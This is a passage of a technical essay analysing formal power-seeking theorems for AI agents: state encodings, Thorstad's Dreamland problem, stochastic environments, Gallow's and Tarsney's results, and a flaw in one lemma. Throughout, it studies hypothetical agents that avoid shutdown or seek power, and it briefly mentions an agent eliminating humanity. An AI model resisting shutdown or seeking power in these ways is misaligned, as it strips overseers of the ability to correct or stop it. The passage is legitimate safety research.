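Turner once accepted that the theorems depend on subjective modelling choices, but rejects this in *MDPs are not subjective*. A trained policy takes in an observation and outputs an action, and its designers decide how to encode both. The observations might be camera images or game screens, and the actions might be numbers sent to motors. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the latest action, those encodings and the environment's dynamics together define the MDP. Saying that being caught by Pac-Man's red ghost is secretly "5 googolplex" different states would then be a factual claim about the encoding, and it is false for the actual game.

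Another commenter replied that this only moves the subjective choice to the encoding. Someone could describe Pac-Man with three states: the start, being caught by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Moving away from the ghost would then leave no more options than moving towards it. Turner answered that the theory doesn't require a single correct encoding. In Turner's view, one predicts what an agent will do by combining the real dynamics with beliefs about how designers will build the agent and what rewards it will get under each design. Turner thought it plausible that the choice of design would make little practical difference, but did not claim to have shown it.

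The requirement about the next observation excludes the three-state Pac-Man, because in the real game, whether a ghost catches the player next depends on where the ghosts are, and the state "living happily ever after" leaves that out. But the requirement excludes only descriptions that are too coarse, so adding a log or any other record of the past never violates it.

Turner's reply is convincing for a system that already exists, because the system's inputs are a matter of fact. For systems that nobody has built, the list of states is also unknown, and the examples above suggest that it can matter a great deal. Treating states as observations also helps least with shutdown, because a robot that is switched off receives no observations, so shutdown is at most a single blank input. If states instead describe the world, there is a separate shutdown state for every arrangement of the world that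 the robot could leave behind.

### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad uses the counting of states to challenge the shutdown result. The Dreamland problem replaces the shutdown state in the two-room environment with a closed region called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room, so most reward functions favour entering it at every discount rate.

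Dreamland needs only three states to be large enough, provided that the agent can also stay in each of them. One state matches the right room's entry and the other two match its inner states. With uniform, independent rewards and γ close to 1, a one-state Dreamland is the same as the old shutdown state, and entering it is optimal with probability about 24%. That probability rises to about 49% for three states, 76% for ten, and 97% for a hundred.

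Thorstad presents defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland and stay there, but then designers could easily remove the danger by giving every agent a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the Dreamland states are and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If a hundred similar states attract an agent no more than one does, we can infer little about how likely an agent is to avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

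Turner's reply about encodings doesn't remove the problem, because Dreamland is a real addition to the environment. An engineer could build it and include it in the agent's inputs, so the theorems apply to it just as they apply to the two rooms.

However, accepting that most agents would go to Dreamland offers less safety than it seems to. An agent that gets a reward of 1 in the right room's upper state and 0 everywhere else will ignore Dreamland, however many states it has. Thorstad objects that such counts are "motivationally inert". If so, they show neither that Dreamland would hold a given agent nor that the agent would resist shutdown. The dilemma still applies to anyone who treats the count as a prediction about trained systems, because they would also have to predict that Dreamland works.

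Assuming that similar states have similar values is closer to how people specify goals. Turner later wrote that practical objectives depend on observed features, such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored, rather than assigning an independent number to each state. The effect on the theorems depends on whether the proof still works when similar states must have similar rewards.

### Treating equivalent states alike

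The obvious way to do this is to sort the states into classes and allow only reward functions that give the same reward to every state in a class. In the example with ten shutdown colours, the classes are shutdown, X and Y.

This restriction breaks the proof if nothing else changes. The proof requires every reward function that favours shutdown to have a permitted rearrangement that favours going on. Suppose all ten shutdown states have a reward of 1, and X and Y have a reward of 0. The two 0s can fall on the twelve final states in 66 ways, but only the original arrangement gives all the shutdown states the same reward, and it favours shutting down. This reward function therefore has no permitted rearrangement that favours going on. Swapping shutdown with X is no longer possible, because a rearrangement that respects the classes must move whole classes onto whole classes, and a class of ten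 can change places only with another class of ten.

The solution is to merge each class into a single state before rearranging the rewards among the classes. The rewards 1, 0 and 0 can then be assigned to shutdown, X and Y in three ways. One favours shutting down and two favour going on, so the share favouring shutdown returns to the original 1/3.

Merging states is valid only if the merged model still predicts what happens next. Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* requires that, for each action, all states in a group have the same probability of moving to each group. Its algorithm starts from any initial grouping of states and splits it only as far as this condition requires, producing a smaller MDP that can be used to solve the original. States that differ only in the action log can be merged, because the log's contents never affect where the agent goes next.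 The Dreamland states can also be merged, because every action there leads to another Dreamland state. Merging them into one state returns the probability of entering Dreamland to 24%, whatever its size.

The repair also works when rewards within a class differ by up to ε. The lowest reward in each class serves as its base level. The partner reward function swaps the base levels of two classes but leaves each state's excess over its base level unchanged. For both the original and the partner, replacing the rewards with their base levels changes the preference between the two sets by at most ε per step. Any preference for the smaller set of more than 2ε per step therefore still reverses.

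Grouping nearly identical states into classes requires someone to choose the boundaries, because small differences add up. Along a series of states, a robot's position may differ by only a millimetre from each state to the next, but by a hundred metres from the first to the last. Choosing where to divide such a series is similar to choosing the spacing of a grid over a continuous space.

Restricting the rewards also affects the alternatives to shutdown, which can make the result stronger or weaker. In the textbook grid world, the probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal falls from 10/11 to 1/2 if goals can only distinguish being on from being off, because there are then only two rewards to compare. In one of Turner's examples, going left gives access to two final states and going right to three. The theorems guarantee only that going right does at least as well as going left in half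 of each orbit. If reward depends only on which of three shapes marks the agent's square, with one shape on the left and two on the right, they guarantee this for two thirds of each orbit.

Some restrictions leave no guarantee. Turner describes an agent at the centre of a grid whose reward is a weighted sum of its two coordinates. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). The two routes mirror each other as arrangements of states. But if both weights are negative, the agent goes left, and exchanging the weights leaves both of them negative. Reversing the preference would require changing their signs, which a rearrangement can't do. In general, Turner requires the swap to turn each plausible reward function that favours the smaller set into another plausible one.

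The environment's dynamics don't determine the classes either. If Dean and Givan's algorithm starts with every state in one class, it stops immediately and leaves the whole world as a single state, because every action leads from that class back to itself. The modeller therefore has to choose the initial grouping by judging which differences matter. Merging Dreamland's states is legitimate because the agent can't leave Dreamland, but the same reasoning applies to each of the two rooms. If the modeller merges the states in each room as well, all three first moves are equally likely to be optimal.

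A defender of the shutdown result who merges the sheep-counting states but keeps the rooms' states separate has to assume that agents' goals depend on finer differences between outcomes in the rooms than between ways of counting sheep. That is plausible for systems trained on tasks in the outside world, because their rewards depend on what happens there. But it is an assumption about training, and the orbit argument was supposed to work for any reward function.

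## Environments in which actions have uncertain effects

In most of the examples so far, an agent that chooses an aisle, a room or the shutdown state always gets there. Real actions can fail, and their effects depend on events outside the agent's control. Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorems formally allow for such uncertainty, but the copy condition is much harder to meet when outcomes are random.

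### Matching the odds

A visit distribution lists expected visits to each state, so its entries depend on the probabilities of an action's outcomes. With γ = 0.9, an action that leads to either of two final states with equal probability has 1 expected visit to the start and 4.5 to each final state. If another action leads to two other final states with probabilities of 51% and 49%, their entries are 4.59 and 4.41. Swapping states only reorders these numbers, so neither option is a copy of the other, and a difference of one percentage point puts this pair of actions outside the theorems.

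The average-reward results have the same difficulty. In a deterministic environment, every policy ends in a loop, and a loop of k states gives each of them a long-run share of 1/k, so two separate loops of the same length have matching shares. When transitions are random, the shares can be any numbers that add up to 1, so having the same number of states no longer guarantees a match. Turner and colleagues concede that "irregular stochasticity" can make the similarity requirement of theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy.

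Random effects preserve the copy when their probabilities follow a regular pattern. For example, if a robot's wheels slip 3% of the time in every aisle of a warehouse, two aisles can be swapped without changing the probability of slipping in either place. Dice and shuffled cards are regular because people designed them to be. There is no such reason for the probability that a particular motor fails or a particular customer complains to equal any other.

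Slight irregularities in the probabilities do limited harm, because the margin argument for nearly symmetrical environments still applies. For example, a 50/50 lottery and a 51/49 lottery differ in 1% of cases, so δ is 0.01. With rewards between 0 and 1, any reward function that favours one action by more than 0.02 per step still has a swapped partner that favours the other.

### When a mixture supplies the copy

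Some mismatched odds need no margin. Suppose action A leads to outcome x1 or x2 with equal probability. Action B leads to a choice between two lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) over y1 and y2, one with 60/40 odds and the other with 40/60. All four outcomes are final states reached after the same number of steps, so only their rewards matter.

Neither of B's lotteries is a copy of A's, but an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between them reaches y1 with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Swapping x1 with y1 and x2 with y2 turns this mixture into an exact copy of A's lottery. Turner and colleagues consider only deterministic policies, which excludes the mixture. An optimal agent would never need it anyway, because the mixture's value is the average of the two lotteries' values, and the better lottery is worth at least that much.

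That last fact repairs the proof. Suppose a reward function favours A. After the swap, the mixture is worth what A was worth before, and B's better lottery is worth at least that much. A is now worth what the mixture was worth before. This is at most the original value of B's better lottery, which was less than the original value of A. So the swapped reward function favours B. For example, let x1, x2, y1 and y2 have rewards of 1, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2. Before the swap, A is worth 0.8 and B is worth 0.62. After it, A is worth 0.55 and B is worth 0.84.

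The values in a reward function with two 1s and two 0s can be arranged in six ways, and B is better in five of them. With independent uniform rewards, B is better about 55% of the time. Turner and Tadepalli's general counting argument applies to this case unchanged, because it requires only a swap that reverses every preference for A, however that reversal comes about.

The copy condition can therefore be relaxed so that the larger set may supply the copies as mixtures of its options. The odds then need only fall within a range, not match exactly. B's mixtures include all the odds between 40/60 and 60/40, so the argument would still hold if A's odds were 51/49 or 57/43. A modeller who is unsure of the exact odds can still apply the argument if the agent has options with odds both above and below them.

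### A sure outcome against a choice of gambles

Mixing lotteries cannot make an outcome more certain than the original lotteries do. Suppose that A leads to outcome x for certain, while B leads to a choice between two 50/50 lotteries, one over y1 and y2 and the other over y2 and y3. No swap of outcomes turns A's sure outcome into a gamble, and no mixture of B's lotteries gives any outcome a probability above one half. This holds even though B appears to give the agent more power, since it offers a further decision and access to three outcomes.

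The rewards 1, 0.96, 0.9 and 0 can fall on the four outcomes in 24 ways.

| Reward of x | Versions that favour A | Versions that favour B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 10 |

When x is worth 0.96, B is worth at most 0.95, from an even chance of 1 and 0.9. When x is worth 0.9, B is worth 0.98, from an even chance of 1 and 0.96, unless y2 is worth 0. In that case B is worth only 0.5, because both of its lotteries include y2.

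With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, there are four versions. A is better in the one where x has the reward of 1, and B is better in the other three. Since one orbit favours A and another favours B, neither action is better "for most reward functions" in this environment, and no proof could show otherwise.

Assuming independent, identically distributed rewards does not determine whether A or B is more likely to be better, either. If the rewards are uniform, B is better with probability 7/12. Suppose instead that each reward's shortfall from 1 is equally likely to have any of a great many orders of magnitude, so that two shortfalls are rarely of similar size. The larger shortfall then dominates any average, and A is better with a probability close to 7/12. An agent that regards most outcomes as nearly perfect and a few as disasters has good reason to avoid gambles. The margin argument does not help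 here. A sure outcome differs from an even gamble in half of all cases, so δ is 0.5 and the margin is 1, the whole range of possible rewards.

Giving B a little more choice restores the tendency. If B also offered an even lottery over y1 and y3, the count for the same rewards would be 12 to 12, and no orbit would favour A, because A could be the better choice only when x had the highest or second-highest of the four rewards. If B had a fourth outcome and an even lottery over every pair, A could be the better choice in at most two fifths of any orbit. B's mixtures still contain no copy of the sure outcome, so even the relaxed copy condition excludes some environments where the conclusion is true.

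### The pull towards predictable choices

Uncertain effects alone can also make some actions more likely to be optimal than others. In an example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, an agent that cares only about the next step can move to state 1 for certain, move to state 3 for certain, or take an even gamble between states 2 and 3. With uniform rewards, a direct calculation gives a 5/12 probability that moving to state 1 is optimal, 1/3 for moving to state 3, and 1/4 for the gamble. If each action led for certain to a different state, all three probabilities would be 1/3, because the agent would pick the state with the highest reward.

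Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), proves a general result of this kind. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires nobody knows, and assigns every possible history a random degree of desirability. Each degree is independent of the others and distributed symmetrically around a common average. Each history includes the agent's choice, so different acts never lead to the same history. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected desirability.

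Suppose further that the degrees all come from the same normal distribution. The expected desirability of an act then has a standard deviation proportional to √(Σp²), where the p's are the probabilities of the histories the act could lead to. The square root is 1 for a sure outcome, about 0.71 for an even gamble between two histories and 0.1 for an even spread over a hundred. Averaging over many histories pulls an act's expected desirability towards the middle, so an act that leaves less to chance is more often the best or the worst. Gallow therefore finds that, with the other acts held fixed, an act becomes more likely to be best as it leaves less to chance. In the paper's example with three acts, the probabilities of being best are 38%, 33% and 29%.

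This bias cannot make any act more than 50% likely to be best. Gallow also proves that random desires of this symmetric kind are equally likely to favour either of any two acts, however much each act leaves to chance. An act is best only if it is better than every rival, and the probability that it is better than any given rival is at most one half.

The ceiling also explains the count of 14 to 10. Under symmetric desires, a sure outcome beats each of B's gambles half the time, so it beats both at most half the time. Only lopsided rewards, such as 1, 0.96, 0.9 and 0, put the sure outcome ahead. Gallow's assumption makes the mirror image of such a goal equally likely, but a claim about "most reward functions" has to hold in every orbit separately.

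Gallow identifies another bias, towards acts that allow more choices later, and the two biases can conflict. For example, suppose an agent can take a sure outcome now or keep open a later choice among ten lotteries. Each lottery gives equal probability to every outcome in its own set, and the sets don't overlap. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed, keeping the choice open is less likely to be better when the lotteries have more outcomes and are therefore less predictable.

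| Outcomes in each lottery | Probability that keeping the choice open is better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 54% |

The agent has ten later options in every row, but those options are worth less when it cannot control their results. Counting options therefore overstates the appeal of a position whose results depend mostly on luck. Under symmetric desires, the figure never falls below 50%, because even a single later lottery would be preferable half the time.

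Having more choices later does not always mean living longer, as Gallow shows with a game of Russian roulette. The agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Nearly all plans begin by playing, so most random desires favour playing. Even if the game allows at most two rounds, about 64% of agents with normally distributed desires would play the first. This result also depends on the choice of states, because it treats survival after one round as a different outcome from survival after two. If goals depended only on whether the agent was alive or dead, half of the agents would favour playing.

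Gallow doubts that the bias towards predictability supports the usual list of convergent goals. An agent that improves its own mind cannot easily foresee what it will then choose, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. Eliminating humanity might make the future more predictable afterwards, but the outcome of the attempt would depend on how people responded. These are judgements about particular situations, not theorems, but anyone who predicts power-seeking from a count of options has to make similar judgements.

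### Gaining POWER by luck

A far-sighted agent in a deterministic environment can lose POWER but never gain it, as in the one-way street example. Turner's thesis proves that, in the limit as γ approaches 1, the same is true in environments with chance events for moves to any state the agent can be certain of reaching. The result does not hold for states the agent might not reach. If every action leads with equal probability to a state with high POWER or a state with low POWER, the starting state's POWER is halfway between theirs, so an agent that reaches the high-POWER state gains POWER.

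However, no action raises POWER on average. For each goal, the starting state's value comes from the action that best suits that goal, so the state's POWER is at least the expected POWER after any single action. When outcomes are uncertain, a prospector can gain POWER by striking gold, but digging does not raise the prospector's expected POWER.

The thesis also considers environments where an agent can get from any state to any other with positive probability. An agent that keeps trying will eventually reach the state it wants, so all states have equal POWER in the same limit. The risk of an accident therefore makes one state more powerful than another only if the agent can never undo the accident.

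### Shutdown when the world carries on

*SurvAIval* (2026), a study of self-preservation in AI agents that use tools, describes the 2021 result as applying "where shutdown is a terminal state". This condition simplifies shutdown by assuming that the agent stays off and by treating everything that happens afterwards as one unchanging state with one reward.

The easier complication is that the agent may have an accident on the way to the alternatives. Suppose a robot can shut down or try to get through a jammed door into another room. Each attempt opens the door with probability 10% and destroys the robot with probability 1%. If the robot keeps trying, it gets through with probability 10/11 and otherwise ends up in the shutdown state. Corollary 6.14 no longer applies, because shutdown is now the only state where the robot can be certain of settling, but its conclusion still holds. Under average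 reward, the value of trying is 10/11 of the room's reward plus 1/11 of the shutdown state's reward, which is more than the shutdown state's reward exactly when the room's reward is higher. The size of the risk doesn't affect this comparison, as long as success is possible.

Shutdown is harder to handle when the world keeps changing afterwards. After a company switches off an AI system, it may build a successor, lose interest or go bankrupt, and a goal about the outside world can depend on which of these happens. If the states describe the world, shutdown leads to a probability distribution over many futures that the agent can no longer influence.

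One result about POWER still holds when actions have uncertain effects. Turner's thesis proves that, for independent, identically distributed rewards from a continuous distribution and discount rates strictly between 0 and 1, a state has the lowest possible POWER exactly when all policies from it produce the same visit distribution. This is true of an agent that has been switched off, whether or not the world freezes, so with uniform rewards its POWER is still 1/2.

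The results about which action is optimal need further conditions. Corollary 6.14 compares states where an agent can remain, which no longer include shutdown. Theorem 6.13 can still apply, but only if the running agent has a long-run option with the same odds as the shutdown lottery. Doing nothing is the natural candidate since, as Tarsney suggests, an agent that stays on but idle might leave the world with the same prospects as one that is shut down. If the states also record whether the agent is on, swapping each future in which it is off with the same future in which it is on but idle turns one lottery into the other. The odds then match because both lotteries describe the world without the agent's influence.

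People's reactions can break this match. An operator who presses the off switch and finds the machine still running is likely to investigate, even if the machine does nothing else. If that reaction changes what happens in 5% of cases, δ is 0.05, and the argument guarantees a reversal only for goals that favour shutdown by more than 0.1. If it changes what happens in most cases, the argument doesn't guarantee a reversal for any goal.

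Gallow's comparison of pairs still gives a bound when the odds don't match. Shutdown leads to a single lottery, and if desires are symmetric and independent, any given alternative with different prospects is better than that lottery half the time. Shutdown is therefore best for at most half of such desires.

The probability that shutdown is best is below half, but how far below depends on which outcomes are predictable. Suppose there are ten alternatives to shutdown and rewards are independent and uniform. If shutdown and all ten alternatives have certain outcomes, shutdown is best with probability 1/11, or about 9%. If shutdown instead leads to an even lottery over a hundred futures while the alternatives remain certain, the probability drops to about 0.1%, because the lottery's expected reward is close to the average and seldom beats all ten alternatives. If shutdown is certain and each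 alternative is an even lottery over its own hundred futures, the probability rises to about 46%. Gallow suggests that this third case may be the realistic one for a "highly novel and disruptive agent", since keeping it running could leave more to chance than shutting it down. An agent that could control events closely would be nearer to the second case.

Many real shutdowns are also temporary. Suppose a machine that is off has a 1% chance of restarting at each step, with its goals and surroundings unchanged. At γ = 0.99, it spends about half of its discounted future switched off, so an agent with almost any goal outside the off state would lose a great deal. At γ = 0.9999, the share falls to about 1%. An agent that maximises average reward loses nothing, because it is certain to restart eventually and the wait does not affect its long-run average. Under the average-reward theorems, which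 supply the main shutdown result, such an agent therefore has no reason to resist a pause.

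## Replacing the decision process with sets of lotteries over outcomes

The proofs in the earlier sections describe an agent's options by counting discounted visits to states, which ties them to a model with states, time steps and fixed dynamics. In 2021 Turner argued that the theorems don't depend on MDPs and apply whenever an agent chooses among finitely many lotteries, assigns each outcome a utility, and picks a lottery with the highest expected utility.

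The claim follows because a lottery's expected utility, the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility, has the same form as a policy's value. The swap argument depends only on this form, so the chain of inequalities and the counting over orbits still work with outcomes in place of states. An MDP is a special case because multiplying a visit distribution by 1 − γ makes its entries add up to 1, which turns it into a lottery over states.

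Using sets of lotteries removes several assumptions. The next state may depend on the whole past, the dynamics may change from step to step, and no discount rate is needed. The agent need not see the true state, since a plan that responds only to observations still produces a lottery. But one set of lotteries must still contain a copy of the other, and the agent must know which lottery each plan produces. The sets must also be finite, because an infinite set may have no best option.

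### Four pixels and a loss of control

In Turner's example, an agent watches a black-and-white screen and flips one pixel with each move. Suppose the screen is two pixels by two and starts blank, and the agent makes four moves, seeing a new screen after each. If it flips pixel 1 first, the screen stays as it is whatever the agent does next. If it flips pixel 2 first, it can keep flipping pixels.

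A utility function here assigns a number to each complete observation history, which is a sequence of four screens. Flipping pixel 1 leads to only one history. Flipping pixel 2 leaves three more moves with four choices each, or 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 histories. That single history can be swapped with each of these 64, so by Turner and Tadepalli's result on multiple copies, at least 64 versions of any utility function favour pixel 2 for every one that favours pixel 1. With fifty moves instead of four, the ratio is 4^49 to 1, or about 3 × 10^29.

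The argument also covers milder losses of control. Suppose the agent can flip only the first two pixels after it flips pixel 1. It can then produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 histories, and the 64 histories available after flipping pixel 2 contain eight separate copies of that set. Flipping pixel 2 is therefore at least as good as flipping pixel 1 in at least eight ninths of every orbit.

In this setting, the symmetry condition holds automatically if the environment is deterministic. Each plan then leads to exactly one history, and a swap can exchange any history with any other, so the larger set always contains a copy of the smaller one. This is true even if the two routes have corridors of different lengths, which was enough to prevent proposition 6.9 from applying. However, goals must be defined over whole histories, with a separate value for each. If the environment is random, each plan leads to a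 lottery over histories, and the probabilities have to match again.

Turner compares this with an MDP version of the same screen. Each state consists of the screen, the time step and whether the agent is alive. The agent stays in its final state forever, so only that state matters under average reward. Turner counts one final state after flipping pixel 1 and 16 after flipping pixel 2, one for each possible screen. The count of 16 is too high because every move flips exactly one pixel, so the number of lit pixels after four moves is always even and only eight screens can appear. The agent could reach all 16 only if it could also leave the screen unchanged and had enough moves.

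| What the goal depends on | Outcomes after flipping pixel 1 | Outcomes after flipping pixel 2 | Largest share of an orbit that can favour pixel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last screen | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |
| The last two screens | 1 | 28 | 1/29 |
| All four screens | 1 | 64 | 1/65 |

With Turner's count of 16, the share in the top row would be 1/17. The gap between the rows grows quickly in longer episodes, because the number of histories quadruples with each move while the number of final screens stays at eight. Turner concluded that giving an ideal planner a random utility function over histories might be far more dangerous than giving a reinforcement learner a random reward function.

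The agent has the same control over the same screen in every row of the table. The ratio rises only because the goals become more detailed, much as it did when a modeller counted ten colours of status light as ten shutdown states. So a figure such as 3 × 10^29 does not measure how strongly the environment pushes an agent towards survival. The direction of the tendency is more robust, because death leaves a single outcome in every row.

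Even the direction disappears if utility ranges over both actions and observations and the environment is deterministic. After flipping pixel 1, the agent still chooses among four actions at each step, although none of them changes the screen. Either first move therefore has 64 possible continuations, and the counts tie exactly, as they did in the regular tree that the unread blog produced. Turner expects optimal behaviour under such goals to look like "random twitching".

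A commenter on Turner's argument described a related experiment with chess programs that gave random scores to positions and searched ahead for the move with the best guaranteed score. Even with random scores, the programs that searched deeper consistently beat the shallower ones. They tended to choose moves that left them with more legal moves later, because a branch with more final positions is more likely to contain an extreme score. This tendency appeared in play against an opponent, with no exact symmetry between the branches.

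In 2023 Turner added a note to the lottery argument, describing the argument as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). Turner's reasons were that real policies are not optimal and that rewards shape a system during training without becoming its goals. These reasons do not concern the environment or affect an argument about an agent that does maximise expected utility.

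### Decision trees and random goals

Tarsney works out the lottery approach in more detail. The agent moves through a finite decision tree in which some branching points are choices and others are chance events with given probabilities. Every path ends in one of at least three outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each choice, which may include randomizing, and so produces a lottery over outcomes. Each action therefore leaves the agent with a set of available lotteries, and the agent takes the action whose set contains the best one.

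Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's goals are "randomly generated" if their distribution meets three conditions. First, every way of reassigning the same utilities among the outcomes is equally likely. Second, every region of possible utility functions has nonzero probability. Third, the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero. Turner and colleagues' orbits still matter in the first condition, which gives every member of an orbit the same weight and so turns a count of members into a probability.

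That condition is also the easiest to dispute. In the discussion of Turner's argument, one commenter asked what would happen if simple utility functions were more likely than complicated ones. Another replied that each function favouring death would still have many partners that were only slightly more complex, but later withdrew the point. Describing a partner requires describing the swap, which may require describing the whole environment. If that takes 100 bits and each bit halves a function's probability, the partner is guaranteed only 1/2^100 of the original function's probability. Having many partners does not help, because specifying which one takes extra bits. The tendency might still exist under such a distribution, but the swap no longer proves it.

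Tarsney grades results by how strongly they predict a choice between two actions. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1. Each property must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

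### Power as having everything the other position offers

On the simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Tarsney calls this inclusion and proves that it is strictly convergent.

The larger set is never worse for the agent, because it contains every lottery in the smaller set. To show that it is sometimes better, consider a lottery that only the larger set contains. With three outcomes, we can draw each lottery as a point in a triangle, where each corner gives one outcome for certain. Because the agent can randomise between strategies, each set of lotteries is a filled-in shape with no dents. The extra lottery lies outside the smaller shape, so a straight line can separate the two. Some utility function rises steadily across that line towards the extra lottery, so under this function the extra lottery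 is better than everything in the smaller set.

Suppose that, for some utility function, the extra lottery has an expected utility higher than that of every other lottery by at least d. Changing each outcome's utility by less than d/2 leaves the extra lottery best, so it is best for a whole region of utility functions, and every such region has positive probability. For all other utility functions, the two sets are equally good and the agent tosses a fair coin. If q is the probability that the larger set is strictly better, the agent chooses it with probability q + (1 − q)/2, which is more than one half because q is positive.

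For example, let one action offer a choice between outcomes x and y, and another a choice among x, y and z. If no two outcomes ever have equal utility, z is best a third of the time, and the agent then chooses the larger set. Otherwise both sets contain the best outcome, and the agent chooses each with probability 1/2. The agent therefore chooses the larger set with probability 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3.

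This proof doesn't require the environment to be symmetrical. Every lottery in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so the comparison holds for each goal separately, without counting rearrangements. The proof also doesn't assume that reassignments are equally likely, so it withstands the objection about simple goals, provided that every region of utility functions has positive probability.

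The ties prevent inclusion from being absolutely convergent. To exclude them, Tarsney defines a stricter relation, interiority, under which every lottery in the smaller set lies inside the larger set with some room on all sides. For the agent's favourite lottery in the smaller set, the larger set therefore contains a version with a little probability moved from a worse outcome to a better one. Any agent that is not indifferent among all outcomes prefers this version, so the agent prefers the larger set with probability 1.

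Suppose a weak position gives each of three outcomes a one-third chance, while a strong one also lets the agent raise any outcome to 40% and lower the others to 30%. If the outcomes have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the weak position has an expected utility of 0.5 and the strong one 0.55. The agent would accept a risk of up to 1/11, or about 9%, of ending up with its worst outcome to reach the strong position. With utilities of 1, 1 and 0, the limit is below 5%. The agent is certain to accept some risk, but how much depends on its goal. Tarsney stresses this willingness to give something up for power, partly in answer to Gallow, who had objected that defining power as the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up makes its usefulness trivial.

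Having room on all sides is a severe requirement. A lottery that gives some outcome zero probability lies on the edge of the triangle, where no larger set can surround it. Interiority therefore never applies when the weaker position lets the agent rule out even one outcome. This excludes every deterministic environment, because each definite plan there rules out all outcomes but one.

Inclusion has more promising uses. Tarsney applies it to survival, assuming, as in the last section, that an idle agent can match the lottery a destroyed one faces. It also applies to free information, which never shrinks the set of available lotteries. Money, energy and computing power come close to interiority, to the extent that they help with every goal. Each example is somewhat idealised, and Tarsney concedes that the two relations will "rarely if ever" rank the options of a real agent. Most choices close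 off some possibilities while opening others. A firm that buys a factory can make things it could not make before, but it no longer has the money, and no strategy restores every prospect it had before the purchase.

Suppose the position with more options can imitate every lottery the other position offers, except for a share δ of the probability. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, an agent that chooses it loses at most δ in expected utility, which is half the margin the swap argument needed. A loss of up to δ may still lead an agent to choose the other position if its goal gives it little use for the extra options.

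The framework also leaves out preferences about the agent's own conduct, such as an aversion to seizing power. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion could defeat any result that holds with probability 1, but suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion. Such preferences would then weaken the tendency to seek power without reversing it. The tendency disappears entirely in Turner's more extreme case, where every sequence of actions gets its own utility, even after the actions have stopped having effects.

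### Relabelling the outcomes

To compare positions that involve trade-offs, Tarsney relaxes inclusion to permuted inclusion. Under this condition, one position has at least as much power as another if its lotteries include all of the other's after some relabelling of the outcomes. This is the copy condition applied to outcomes instead of states, except that the relabelling need not swap outcomes in pairs.

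Tarsney states that permuted inclusion is weakly convergent. This is true for pairwise swaps but not for every relabelling, for the same reason that three-way cycles were excluded from the MDP theorems. Suppose going left gives outcome o1 with probability 2/3 and o2 with probability 1/3, while going right gives o2 with probability 2/3 and o3 with probability 1/3. Relabelling o1 as o2, o2 as o3 and o3 as o1 turns the left lottery into the right one, so the definition gives the two actions equal power. But of the three goals that value one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, two favour going right and only one favours going left.

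| Outcome worth 1 | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| o2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| o3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Going right is better in two of the three versions. A distribution concentrated near these three versions, with a little probability spread over all other utility functions, meets all three conditions for random goals, and the agent goes right about two thirds of the time. The proof assumes that a set of lotteries is always as likely to be better than its relabelled version as to be worse, but a three-way cycle does not guarantee this. Requiring pairwise swaps, as Turner and colleagues do, fixes the result.

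Strictly more power in this sense does not always make an action more likely, even with a pairwise swap. In Tarsney's example, going up leads to one lottery, while going down leads to a choice between two.

| Option | Probability of o1 | Probability of o2 | Probability of o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, lottery A | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, lottery B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping o1 and o2 turns the lottery for going up into lottery A, and lottery B is an extra option. But o3 has the same probability in every lottery, so only the comparison between o1 and o2 matters. An agent goes up if it prefers o1 and down if it prefers o2, and the two preferences are equally likely. Lottery B improves the result only for agents that would have gone down anyway.

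This example conflicts with the strict clause of theorem 6.13, which adds to the tendency described earlier. Under that clause, if the larger set has a non-dominated option beyond its copy of the smaller set, it must do strictly better than the smaller set in at least one orbit. Tarsney's example meets the theorem's conditions if we treat the three outcomes as terminal states. Going down contains a copy of going up, there are no other long-run options to interfere, and lottery B is uniquely best whenever o2 has a higher reward than o1. But the swap makes the count a tie in every orbit, so the strict clause is false as stated.

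The mistake is in lemma E.26 in the paper's appendix. The proof shows that the extra option is uniquely best for some reward functions and concludes that adding it makes the larger set more likely to be optimal. That follows only if the copied option would have lost for some of those reward functions. Here it never does, because lottery A already beats going up whenever lottery B is best.

The main clause of theorem 6.13, which guarantees at least a tie, does not use this step. The error also does not undermine the strict result for shutdown when an agent can settle in at least two other states. Suppose a reward function gives the highest reward to one of those states, the next highest to shutdown, and the lowest to the other state, which serves as shutdown's copy. The agent then prefers the extra state to shutdown, whereas it would have preferred shutdown to the copy. The error matters for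 random environments, where an additional option may be useful only to agents that would have made the same choice without it. Such an option can still add POWER. With uniform rewards and no discounting, going down gives POWER of about 0.53 and going up gives 0.50, although each is optimal half the time.

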